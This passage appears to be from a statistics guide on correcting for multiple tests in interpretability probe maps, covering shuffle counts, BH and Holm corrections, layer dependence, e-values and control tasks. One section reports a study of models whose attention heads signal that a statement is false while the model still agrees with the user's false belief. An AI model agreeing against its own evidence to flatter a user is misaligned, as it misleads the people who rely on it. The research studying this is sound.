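The number of shuffles in a permutation test limits what any correction can find. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. On a map of 1,600 cells, BH at 5% compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/1,600, which reaches 1/201 only when k is at least 160. BH will therefore declare either at least 160 cells positive or none.

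Using too few shuffles could hide a very clear result. If one property is decodable at all 32 layers and the other 49 are not decodable at any layer, BH will almost certainly find nothing with 200 shuffles, even if every probe for the decodable property is 100% accurate. In general, if BH reports any positives with B shuffles, it must report at least m/(q(B + 1)) of them, rounded up, where m is the number of tests and q is the target false-discovery rate.

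| Shuffles per cell | Smallest p-value | Fewest positives BH can declare on 1,600 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.005 | 160 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 32 |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 7 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 31,999 | 0.00003125 | 1 |

Bonferroni needs at least 31,999 shuffles to declare any cell positive, and so does BH if only one cell has a real effect. With 999 shuffles, BH can detect a property that is decodable at all 32 layers, but only if the probe beats every shuffled run at every layer or enough cells in other rows also have low p-values.

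The number of shuffles also limits smaller studies. Jalal-Kamali tested 20 layers with 200 shuffles each, and the probe beat all its shuffled runs at 16 of them. The smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles is about 0.005, so none of the 16 could pass Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0025 for 20 tests. BH would accept all 16 because its threshold for the 16th-smallest p-value is 0.04.

A map of 1,600 cells takes 320,000 shuffled runs at 200 shuffles per cell and about 51 million at 31,999. Training 51 million logistic probes is rarely practical. Braun's shortcut for ridge probes took 1.19 milliseconds per shuffle on 2,000 examples. At that speed, the 51 million runs would take about 17 hours, plus a few hours to prepare the matrices.

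A researcher should therefore choose the number of shuffles, B, before she starts, based on the smallest group of cells she would want to detect, such as four neighbouring layers for one property. B must be large enough for a group of that size to pass the correction.

### Which tests belong together

All these calculations depend on m, the number of tests in the family, which is the set of tests the researcher corrects together. A reasonable rule is to include every test that could have supplied the result she reports. If she would have been willing to report either part of speech at layer 5 or sentiment at layer 20, both tests belong in the family.

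For a claim about one property, the family of tests includes at least every layer the researcher tested, since she would have reported whichever layer succeeded. For a claim about the whole map, the family includes the tests in all the cells.

Correcting each property separately can give different results from correcting the whole map. In the example with ten real properties and 40 empty ones, correcting the whole map leaves 13 false positives scattered over the empty rows. If the researcher corrects each row separately, each empty row has at most a 5% chance of containing any positives, so on average no more than two of the 40 will contain any. But if all 50 rows are empty, separate correction can still leave two or three rows with false positives, while correcting the whole map usually leaves none. Separate correction makes sense if she would have tested each property anyway, but then she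 should not present the few rows with positives as the finding.

Models, probe types and token positions add to the count in the same way:

- **Models.** If the researcher asks what each model represents, she can correct each model's map separately. If she asks which of several models represent a property, she should correct across the models.
- **Probe types.** Training both a linear probe and an MLP for every cell and reporting the better result makes 3,200 tests. It remains 1,600 if she chose one type in advance and uses the other only as a check.
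- **Token positions.** Reading the activations at ten positions makes 16,000 tests, even if she publishes the map for only one of them because it looked clearest.

When a map grows tenfold, Bonferroni becomes ten times stricter. BH doesn't become stricter if the new cells have the same mix of p-values, because k and m grow together. Adding mostly empty cells makes BH stricter, and adding easy ones makes it more lenient. Suppose the researcher's map has ten real properties, and she adds 30 more that any probe can read at every layer. The BH cut-off rises from 0.010 to 0.026, and the expected number of false positives in the 40 empty rows rises from 13 to 33. She should therefore choose the family of tests before seeing the results, and leave out properties that serve only to show that the probes work.

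*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used several families of tests. It tested whether particular components of 14 language models respond to moral content or to judgments of any kind, and it corrected the results of these tests rather than probe results. For attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, the family was all the heads in one model. Other tests concerned the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many learned directions. Their family was all the features of one autoencoder, between 16,384 and 32,768. Tests with one result per model formed a family of 14 for each prompt format and comparison.

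They kept their two main hypotheses separate from the FDR-corrected searches. They wrote them down before running any model on the new prompts and tested each at 0.025, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for two tests. It is sensible to use strict control for the few claims the paper depends on and FDR control for the searches.

Liga and colleagues were also able to run 50,000 shuffles in one of their analyses of heads because each shuffle only regrouped effects they had already measured. For a model with 512 heads, 10,239 shuffles are enough for a single head to pass BH. Running that many is harder when each shuffle requires retraining a probe.

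### A corrected map of grammaticality probes

Li and Kim (2026) corrected their probe results in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, which tested whether 25 language models represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their probe averages the representations of each kind of sentence and separates the two kinds along the direction from one average to the other. They fitted the probe on each of 40 datasets, which cover different kinds of grammatical error, and tested each fitted probe on all 40. Each model's map therefore has 1,600 cells, with training datasets on one axis and test datasets on the other. The map has no layer axis because every probe reads the final layer.

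For each cell, they fitted the probe 100 times on different random samples of sentences and compared the accuracies with those of probes fitted to shuffled labels. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, and corrected the p-values with Holm's method. For m tests, this method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni correction, it limits the chance of any false positive, but it always keeps at least as many results as Bonferroni does. A cell's probes also had to beat those fitted to shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points.

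At the end of the sentence, the share of cells that met both conditions ranged from 7.8% (about 125 cells) in Pythia-14m, the smallest model, to 94.4% (about 1,510 cells) in Llama-3.1-8B.

The 5-point margin probably excluded more cells than Holm's method did. Suppose the accuracies in both groups have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. The difference between two averages of 100 runs then has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a gap of 5 points is seven standard errors. That gap would remain significant after correction for 1,600 tests or for all 120,000 cells in the study (25 models, three positions in the sentence and 1,600 cells each), so the choice of family would make little difference.

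The p-values are so small partly because the test compares runs whose fitting samples overlap heavily. Most datasets have 2,000 sentences, and each run fits the probe on 1,600 from one dataset. More runs would make the p-values even smaller without adding any sentences. The test shows that a result doesn't depend on which sentences the researchers sampled for fitting, but not that it would hold for a new set of sentences, and no correction to the p-values can show that.

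Li and Kim also probed the token just before the error, where nothing yet makes one sentence less grammatical than the other, and found no sensitivity there in any model. Other researchers could do the same by adding cells where the property cannot be present and counting how many come out positive. The check is weaker in this study because Li and Kim chose the 5-point margin after seeing that probes at this position gave values between −2.62% and 1.65%.

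### Corrections for other kinds of test

Experiments that change a model's activations or weights have the same multiple-testing problem, and other recent studies correct for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes both probing and causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies attention heads that seem to signal that a statement is false, even when the model goes on to agree with a user who believes it. Pandey tested the effect of these heads in six models with three interventions: replacing their output with its average, removing a direction from the activations, and copying activations from one run into another. After Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction across the 18 tests, 14 had an adjusted p-value below 0.05.

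The correction changed none of the 18 outcomes. The adjusted values imply that the uncorrected p-values were about 0.018 or less for the 14 positive results and at least 0.35 for the other four. A Bonferroni correction would have kept 12 of the 14 positive results.

Pandey explains all four failures, but one explanation is doubtful. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with false beliefs only 3.5% of the time before the intervention, which Pandey says left little room for change. But a different intervention raised the rate by 27 points in the same model. Pandey also reports p-values of exactly zero for two other tests, on Mistral-7B, a kind of value Phipson and Smyth warned against for permutation tests.

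Liga and colleagues found a case where correction could not help because the comparison was misleading. They copied one attention head's output from a run on a phrase such as "comforting a crying child" into a run on "mocking a crying child", and measured how much the model's moral judgment changed. They tested whether each head had a larger effect on moral pairs like this than on neutral ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads passed after correction for multiple tests.

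These results reflected a real difference between the moral and neutral pairs, since the average head had an effect 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. Almost any head would therefore differ. The two sets of pairs also had different sentence endings and answer words, as well as different content. When Liga and colleagues instead measured each head's share of the total effect on a pair, between 20 and 107 heads per model remained significant.

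They then took the ten heads in each model with the largest differences in the first test and tried them on new pairs. The comparison pairs now involved other kinds of judgment, such as rudeness or imprudence, in the same prompt format. When the prompts ended in "is morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the others, with a ratio of 1.00 and a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. BH limits how often researchers reject true null hypotheses. Here the null hypothesis was false for most heads, but for a reason unrelated to morality. A row of part-of-speech probes that succeed by identifying words would also survive correction.

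### Reporting a bound instead of correcting

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for individual neurons that medical language models rely on to answer exam questions. For each candidate neuron, they evened out the sizes of its output weights and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one. They counted a neuron as an "anchor" if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for randomly chosen neurons. They kept this lenient cut-off and estimated how many false positives it would produce.

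If the effects of random neurons follow a normal curve, about 2.3% of neurons with no special effect will pass. Between 451 and 512 candidates reached this test in each of the six fine-tuned models, so we would expect at most about 12 anchors per model by chance. The expected share of false anchors is therefore at most 18% in MedGemma, which had 66 anchors, and at most 27% in the model with the fewest, which had 38.

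BH uses this ratio of expected false positives to observed positives. It lowers the cut-off until the ratio is 5% or less, whereas Shreyas and colleagues keep the cut-off fixed and report the ratio. Their approach is reasonable for conclusions about the whole set of anchors, since a few ordinary neurons will only dilute the set's average effect, but it would be a poor basis for claims about any one neuron.

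The same calculation casts doubt on the anchors in the models before medical fine-tuning, 9 in Gemma-4B and 12 in Qwen-2.5-7B. If about 500 candidates reached the test in these models too, chance could account for nearly all of these anchors. Shreyas and colleagues also consider these sets unreliable and draw no conclusions from comparing them with the fine-tuned models' anchors.

The researchers did correct their p-values for a smaller question. Some anchors help a model on one medical benchmark but reduce its preference for the correct answer on another, and they tested whether these anchors are in deeper layers than the rest. The p-values were 0.002 for MedGemma, 0.011 for BioMed-L3 and at least 0.19 for the other four fine-tuned models. BH adjusts the 0.011 to 0.033 (0.011 × 6/2), but Holm adjusts it to 0.055 (0.011 × 5), so the BioMed-L3 result is significant at the 5% level only with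 BH. If the family had also included the four base models and none of them had produced a small p-value, BH would have adjusted the 0.011 to 0.055 (0.011 × 10/2), and the result would not have been significant with either method.

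## What if neighbouring layers are nearly copies, or the best layer is picked afterwards?

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure uses the p-values in a probe map without regard to their positions. But the cells in a row are related, because each layer of a transformer adds to the previous layer's output and passes on the sum. Much of what a probe can read at layer 12 was therefore already there at layer 11. *Readable, Faithful, Used* compared the distances between demographic groups at different layers of Mistral-7B. The distances at layers 1 and 2 correlated at 0.90 with each other and at about 0.78 with those at layer 11.

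The direction that encodes a property can change faster than this. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured a concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the average activations for sentences that express the concept and sentences that don't. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers in which a concept takes shape had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). But a map has a separate probe for each layer, so the probes can fit these different directions and still get the same sentences wrong.

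All the cells in a row also share the same labelled examples. If the labels are assigned by coin toss and longer sentences happen to get "true" more often, a probe at any layer that represents sentence length can beat chance. One coincidence in the data can therefore affect the whole row.

### When BH remains valid

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives two conditions under which BH keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) below its target. Either the p-values of cells with no real effect are independent of each other and of the rest, or the p-values have a kind of positive dependence that Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli defined in 2001. Roughly, a higher p-value in a cell with no real effect must never make high p-values elsewhere less likely.

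Accuracies at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so positive dependence is plausible for an ordinary probe map, though hard to verify. It is less plausible if the researcher tests whether each layer improves on the one before. A score at layer 5 that is high by chance makes the gain from layer 4 to layer 5 look larger and the gain from layer 5 to layer 6 look smaller, which moves the two test results in opposite directions.

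Under the worst possible dependence, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), BH's false discovery rate can exceed its target by a factor of up to about the logarithm of the number of tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version protects against this by dividing the target q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 1,600 cells this sum is about 8, so a target of 5% becomes about 0.6%. If 400 cells pass, the cut-off falls from 0.0125 to 0.0016, and a probe tested on 200 sentences needs an accuracy of 61% instead of 58.5%. The correction also requires more shuffles. With 999 shuffles per cell, BH can declare positives only if at least 32 cells pass, and the stricter version only if at least 255 do. That is a lot of lost sensitivity and extra computation to guard against a worst case that ordinary above-chance tests are unlikely to resemble, but it is easier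 to justify for tests of differences between layers.

### Whole rows of false positives

Dependence between cells changes how false positives are distributed, even when BH keeps their average share below 5%. If the cells are independent, BH leaves about 13 false positives scattered across the empty rows of the earlier map, which has ten real properties and 40 empty ones.

Suppose that all 32 layers are exact copies. Each property then has the same p-value at every layer, so BH gives the same result as it would for 50 tests. About 64% of studies have no false positives. In the other 36%, at least one empty property is positive at all 32 layers. The FDR is 4%, as in the previous case, but a researcher would probably dismiss a few isolated cells and believe a complete row.

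Real maps fall between these extremes. A run of positive cells in neighbouring layers is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent positive cells would be, because they may all reflect the same chance result.

### One test for all the layers

A maximum-statistic permutation test takes the overlap between layers into account without requiring the researcher to estimate it. For one property:

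1. Train and score a probe at every layer on the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use this same shuffled list at every layer.
3. Retrain and score all the probes, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B of these highest scores.
5. For each layer, count how many of the B highest scores are at least as good as its real score. If there are b of them, the layer's adjusted p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1).

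If the layers are nearly copies, the best of 32 shuffled scores is barely higher than any one of them, and the test is almost as lenient as a test of a single layer. If the layers are independent, the best score is usually much higher and the test is stricter. Either way, the test limits the chance of any false positive in the row. The adjusted p-values require no further correction for the number of layers, so 199 shuffles can give a p-value of 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would take at least 639 shuffles.

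*Readable, Faithful, Used* applies this test to an experiment that changes activations. Mistral-7B receives a description of a survey respondent, such as the person's race and religion, followed by a survey question. The experiment replaces the description's activations at one layer with those for another group. It measures how far the model's predicted answers move towards that group's real answers, compared with the same replacement at a randomly chosen layer.

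The experiment covers all 32 layers and six pairs of attributes. Each pair of attributes has 240 items (12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each). If a layer has no effect, its difference from the random layer is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test flips signs at random instead of shuffling labels. It uses the same flips at every layer and records the highest t-value (the average effect divided by its standard error).

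The 20 questions for each pair of groups are not independent, because they share the same two descriptions. The study therefore also averages the results for each pair and flips the signs of the 12 averages in all 4,096 combinations. The table gives the p-values for the best of the 32 layers under both versions. The last column gives the p-value for layer 11 alone, using the 12 averages.

| Attributes | Best layer, 240 items | Best layer, 12 pairs | Layer 11 alone, 12 pairs |
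|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

With 240 items treated as independent, four of the six results are significant at 0.05. With 12 pairs, none is.

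The layer with the largest average effect may not have the strongest evidence. For race and religion, replacing activations at layer 7 had an average effect of 0.0030, but the effect varied too much between items to pass the test. Layer 1 passed with an average effect of only 0.0010 because its effect varied less. For religion and party, layers 11 and 12 had the largest effects, but layer 8 passed. The paper presents these cases as a warning against ranking layers by effect size alone, and the warning is sound. But both results passed only when the test treated the 240 items as independent. When the test counts 12 pairs instead, neither result passes, and the best layer for race and religion changes from 1 to 8.

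For race and ideology, the p-value for layer 11 is 0.0020 if the researcher tests only that layer and 0.066 if it is the best of 32. The second p-value is 33 times the first, so the test was no more lenient here than Bonferroni, which multiplies by 32. Some other layers must produce t-values as high as layer 11's by chance more often than layer 11 does, and those layers raise the highest t-values in the shuffled data. Comparing the layers by their individual p-values instead of their t-values would avoid this problem.

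### Testing properties before layers

On a whole map, a researcher can first ask which properties are decodable anywhere and then look for layers only within those. Yoav Benjamini and Marina Bogomolov published a general method for this in 2014. With 50 properties and 32 layers, it can work as follows:

1. Run the maximum-statistic test for each property and take the adjusted p-value of its best layer as the p-value of the property.
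2. Apply BH at 5% to the 50 property p-values. Call the number that pass R.
3. Within each property that passed, declare a layer positive if its adjusted p-value is at most 0.05 × R/50.

If ten properties pass, the level in step 3 is 0.01. It has to be stricter than 0.05 because the researcher is now looking only at properties she selected for their low p-values. Every property that passes has at least one positive layer, since its best layer already had to meet the same level to pass BH.

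The method keeps the expected share of reported properties with at least one false layer at or below 5%. The basic proof assumes that different properties have independent p-values, which is doubtful if the p-values all come from the same sentences. The method needs far fewer shuffles than testing every cell. A single decodable property can pass step 2 with 999 shuffles, whereas a single cell on the full map needs 31,999.

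The simplest remedy is to choose one statistic before seeing the results, such as the accuracy at a particular layer or the average over all layers. An average is a poor choice for a property that appears in only a few layers. If accuracy rises by 8 points at four of the 32 layers, the average rises by only 1 point.

A researcher can also choose a few cells in advance. In one experiment on networks with random weights, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* fixed eight tests per network, one for each combination of two layers, two perturbation strengths and two distances from the perturbed text. For eight tests, 199 shuffles were enough, because the smallest p-value they can produce, 0.005, is below the strictest Holm threshold of 0.05/8 = 0.00625. All eight tests passed in all three networks.

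### Why the best layer looks too good

The maximum-statistic test gives a valid p-value for the best layer, but the accuracy reported for that layer is still inflated. If 32 independent probes guess at random on 200 balanced sentences, the best of them gets about 57% right on average. The inflation is smaller when the layers overlap, and it disappears if they are exact copies.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* shows how large the inflation can be when there are many candidates. A separate analysis in the paper scored each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads by how well the distances between groups in its activations matched the distances between those groups' real survey answers. When the researchers shuffled the groups, the best head still had an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the attributes.

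With the real groups, the best head for race and religion had a correlation of 0.45. When the head was chosen on half of the groups and scored on the other half, or chosen using three wordings of the prompt and scored on a fourth, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. For age and party, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. Some of the drop may come from scoring on fewer groups or a single wording, but the original peak correlations were clearly too high.

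*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* used three sets of passages, created with different random seeds. It chose the layer for its probe of perturbed sentences using two sets, scored the probe on the third, and repeated this with each set held out in turn. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model before any training, with a perturbation of strength 2 at layer 0, the chosen layer was 60 in all three rounds. The average accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 10.1% for shuffled labels and 11.1% for guessing among the nine sentences.

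The three scores depend on one another because each set helps choose the layer in two of the rounds. All three sets also draw on the same pool of 100 sentences, so the method protects against choosing a layer that suits only one set, but not against peculiarities of the pool.

The paper's main comparison perturbed the sentences at layer 0 and probed layer 24, settings that the researchers chose after looking at the full set of results, without held-out selection. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was 98.3% accurate and the model's own answers were at chance, a gap far too large to result from picking the best layer. But the choice of settings greatly affects what the fully trained base model appears able to report. Its own answers were 89.6% accurate when the perturbation was at layer 0 and only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. The paper reports both figures.

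The choice of layer may not hold up, even if the score replicates on new data. Henry proposes reading a concept at the "handoff layer", just after the stretch of layers in which its direction rotates. Henry compared this layer with the one where the concept is most separable by removing the concept's direction at each and measuring how much the concept's separability fell at the end of the network.

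Henry then tested whether the handoff layer did better only because it was chosen and measured on the same sentences. For 134 combinations of model and concept, Henry split the sentence pairs into two halves, A and B, and measured everything on B. The handoff layer did better in 84.3% of cases when Henry chose it using B, and in 83.6% when Henry chose it using A. There was almost no inflation, probably because the method chooses the layer by where a region ends and not by the score being tested. However, the two halves led to the same layer in only 55.2% of cases.

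Henry concludes that the exact layer matters little as long as it lies in the region where the direction has settled. Even settling may not matter, because in another of Henry's experiments the handoff layers did better than other layers at similar depths in 263 of 493 cases, which is not significantly better than chance. A researcher who finds a peak at layer 14 should therefore repeat the selection on different halves of the data and report the range of layers that come out best.

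### E-values

BH has difficulty with dependence because it uses p-values. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this difficulty by using e-values to measure evidence instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a researcher ends up with after betting $1 against the null hypothesis, on terms that give her no expected profit if it is true. If the null hypothesis is true, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ending up with $20 or more, so a result that large is evidence against it.

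The corresponding version of BH, called e-BH, works as follows for m tests and a target q:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq).
3. Declare the k largest positive.

On a map of 1,600 cells with a 5% target, a cell that passes alone needs an e-value of at least 32,000. If 32 cells pass, each needs at least 1,000, and if 400 pass, each needs at least 80.

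The proof is short. If R cells are positive, each has an e-value of at least m/(Rq), so 1/R is at most q/m times its e-value. The share of false positives is the sum of 1/R over the positive cells with no real effect, so it is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all cells with no real effect. Each of these e-values averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most q times the share of cells with no real effect, as *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) also shows. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the terms are related, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the proof still works if some e-values of cells with no real effect average more than 1, as long as the sum of these e-values averages at most m.

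E-values also give the researcher more freedom in what she reports. The guarantee holds for any set of S cells whose e-values are all larger than m/(Sq), even if she picks the set after seeing the results. She can leave out the ten obvious properties if the remaining cells meet the higher threshold for a smaller set. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* points out that no such rule holds for p-values.

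But e-BH often finds fewer real effects, especially if the e-values come from p-values. Wang and Ramdas give one conversion, 1/√p − 1, which turns the smallest p-value from 999 shuffles into an e-value of about 31. On the 1,600-cell map, e-BH would then have to declare at least 1,045 cells positive to declare any, whereas BH would need only 32.

### Finding behaviours in generative models

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested e-BH on the behaviour of language and image models. They had one language model search for patterns in another model's output, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. When they applied no statistical test, about 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false.

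Madras and colleagues then reserved half of the queries for testing. They calculated a p-value for each proposed pattern from new outputs, converted it to an e-value and applied e-BH with a target of 10%. The false discovery rate fell to about 10% on average, though it was higher on some tasks. The number of true discoveries fell by 36%. They had no list of correct answers, so they estimated these figures by retesting each pattern on 100 new queries.

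E-BH requires the researcher to fix the number of hypotheses, or at least an upper limit, in advance. This is awkward for an open-ended search, and a high limit makes the test stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues' DISCO method instead adapts to the number of hypotheses actually tested. To keep its guarantee on the false discovery rate, it stops testing a hypothesis after strong evidence or a fixed number of rounds, and limits the searching model's access to earlier results. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with such a guarantee. Probe maps don't need this adaptation, because the number of cells is known from the start.

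### From saved bits to an e-value

E-values for probes can be computed directly, without converting p-values. Wang and Ramdas note that a likelihood ratio against a fully specified null hypothesis is an e-value. The online code supplies such a ratio, because it predicts each block of labels with a probe trained only on earlier blocks. The argument that follows is derived from these definitions, not from experiments on probes.

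Suppose the null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the representations and of each other, and that label y has a known probability p₀(y). Let q(yᵢ | xᵢ) be the probability that the online code gives to the i-th label, and multiply the ratios for all n labels:

E = ∏ q(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p₀(yᵢ).

If the null hypothesis is true, the average of each ratio, given all earlier blocks, is

Σ_y p₀(y) × q(y | xᵢ) / p₀(y) = Σ_y q(y | xᵢ) = 1.

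The product therefore also has an average of 1, which makes E an e-value. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ E = −Σ log₂ p₀(yᵢ) − (−Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | xᵢ)).

The first sum is the length of a code that does not use the representations, and the second is the length of the online code. If the online code is b bits shorter, the e-value is 2ᵇ.

On the map of 1,600 cells, if only one cell passes, it needs an e-value of 32,000, or a saving of about 15 bits. If 32 cells pass, each needs about 10 bits, and if 400 pass, about 6.3. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the online code for the real property saved 670 bits, far more than necessary. The threshold is harder to reach with small datasets. A probe already trained on other data saves just over 15 bits on 200 balanced sentences if it gives its preferred label a probability of 0.66 and is right 66% of the time. Bonferroni correction requires 64.5%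 accuracy on the same number of sentences, so the e-value threshold is only slightly more demanding in this favourable case. A probe that had to learn from the same 200 sentences would save less.

The derivation depends on the null code using the correct probabilities. If a coin toss decides each label, the null code uses exactly 1 bit per label. If the researcher instead selects exactly 100 true and 100 false sentences, the last labels become predictable from the earlier ones. The correct null code then takes about 196 bits, so comparing the online code with 200 bits would overstate the saving by about 4 bits.

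The labels must also be independent. Suppose 20 tokens from one statement share a label, and a probe that has learned nothing gives "true" a probability of 0.6 for each of them. If the statement is true, the e-value is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and if it is false, the e-value is close to zero. The average of these two e-values is about 19 instead of 1, so the researcher should code only one label per statement. Nothing that affects a prediction, including the choice of penalty or when to stop training, may depend on the labels being predicted or on later labels.

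She also can't try several orders of the examples and keep the shortest code. She can average the e-values from different orders, since an average of e-values is always an e-value. For the same reason, she can average the 32 e-values in a row to get one e-value for the property, however similar the layers are. With 50 properties, a single property then needs an average of 1,000, or 10 bits. If only one layer contains the property, dividing by 32 removes 5 bits, so that layer again needs 15 bits.

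A large e-value rejects only the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the representations. In the example with 1,000 labels, the online code also saved 345 bits on the control labels.

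## How are the controls and the correction combined in one map?

False-discovery-rate correction limits only false rejections of the null hypothesis tested in each cell. For most probe maps, that hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the representations. If a probe has memorised words, the hypothesis is false in every cell of its row, so the p-values are tiny and the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure correctly keeps all of those cells. A map can therefore have a false discovery rate well below 5% and still consist mostly of cells in which the probe memorised words.

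False-discovery-rate correction does not remove features that are related to the label only through a confound. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran 400 messages about patients through the language model Qwen 2.5 7B and tested each of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for a relation to hazard. Of the messages, 144 described a hazard. After BH correction at 5%, 3,695 features passed. But a physician had written half of the messages for the study, while the other half were real. The physician's half contained 92% of the hazards and only 27% of the harmless messages, so a feature that responded only to the physician's style would also be related to hazard.

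To avoid this, the researcher should test each cell against its control and then correct those p-values.

### Testing each cell against its control

Some controls that help describe a probe are unsuitable for a statistical test. Suppose a probe predicts whether a word is literal or figurative, as in "a cold day" and "a cold reply", with 56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In a control that gives each word one random label, the same probe might reach 75% by memorising words. Its accuracy on the real task is then 19 points lower than on the control, but memorising words may explain little of the 56%, because "cold" is literal in some sentences and figurative in others.

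For this property, she should instead shuffle the real labels among the occurrences of each word, to measure how well the probe can do from the word alone. If the control accuracy is 52%, the gap is 4 points. For a property that the word always determines, she still needs a random label for each word.

Assigning each token a separate random label, as in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), would only test the probe against chance again.

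The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Before training any probe, fix the properties, the layers, the probe and its settings, and the family of tests to correct together.
2. For each property, choose a control for the likeliest rival explanation, such as the word, the topic or the source of the text.
3. Draw about 20 random control tasks for each property and train a control probe on each of them at every layer.
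4. Divide the test data into independent groups, such as documents. In each group, subtract the average control accuracy from the real accuracy, and test whether the average difference is above zero.
5. Test the real accuracy against chance as well, and keep the larger of the two p-values.
6. Correct these p-values across the family, with a method that suits the dependence between layers.
7. Report the accuracies, gaps and codelengths beside the corrected p-values, along with a map for a network with random weights.

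In step 3, the control probes should go through the same tuning as the real ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, each control probe reuses the penalty chosen for the real probe. This saves time, but a penalty that suits the real labels may suit the control labels less well and make the gap between them look larger.

The control task needs to be drawn several times because a single draw may be unusually easy or hard. Jiang used ten shuffles and three trained networks for each combination of task, architecture and layer. For bracket depth, the average control accuracies all fell between 24.15% and 24.32%, so more shuffles would have changed little.

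The paired test in step 4 compares the real and control probes on the same documents, so a document that is difficult for both has little effect on the result. If there are G documents and K control tasks, a cautious standard error for the gap is

√(s_d²/G + s_c²/K),

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between documents and s_c is the standard deviation of the control accuracies between draws. The formula slightly overstates the error, because the differences between documents already include some of the variation between draws. With 100 documents, an s_d of 20 points and an s_c of 1.5 points, the standard error is 2.5 points for one draw and 2.03 for 20.

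This test needs 32,000 control probes, twenty draws for each of 1,600 cells, whereas a permutation test that could detect a single positive cell would need about 51 million. However, the researcher has to assume that the documents are independent. The test also treats the trained real probe as fixed, so it does not show that a probe trained on different documents would do as well.

Step 5 guards against a poor control. Control probes sometimes score below chance because they overfit, and a useless real probe would then seem to beat them. Taking the larger p-value requires a cell to pass both tests.

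### A map of three properties and four layers

In an invented example, a researcher probes four layers for three properties of words in context: whether the word is a noun or a verb, whether its sentence is positive or negative, and whether it is used figuratively. Each property has two equally common labels. The test data are 100 documents with ten labelled words each, and every accuracy and gap has a standard error of about 2 points. For all three controls, she shuffles the real labels among the occurrences of each word.

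The table gives the accuracy on the real labels, then on the control.

| Property | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 70 / 62 | 84 / 62 | 88 / 61 | 86 / 60 |
| Sentiment | 69 / 70 | 71 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 70 / 70 |
| Figurative use | 51 / 51 | 53 / 51 | 56 / 52 | 52 / 51 |

She begins with the usual test against chance. Every noun-or-verb and sentiment cell is at least nine standard errors above 50%. Figurative use has one significant cell, at layer 3, with a p-value of 0.0013. In total, nine of the 12 cells are significant, and all nine remain so after BH correction at 5%.

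Testing the gaps instead gives these p-values:

| Property | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 0.00003 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Figurative use | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 0.31 |

The sentiment row disappears because words such as "prize" and "loss" mostly occur in one kind of sentence, and a probe given only how often each word occurs in positive sentences does as well as the real probe. Figurative use still has a p-value below 0.05 at layer 3, but it is the fifth smallest of 12 and exceeds the BH threshold of 0.021 for that rank. Its adjusted p-value is 0.055.

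The next table lists the positive layers after each step.

| Step | Noun or verb | Sentiment | Figurative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test against chance | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
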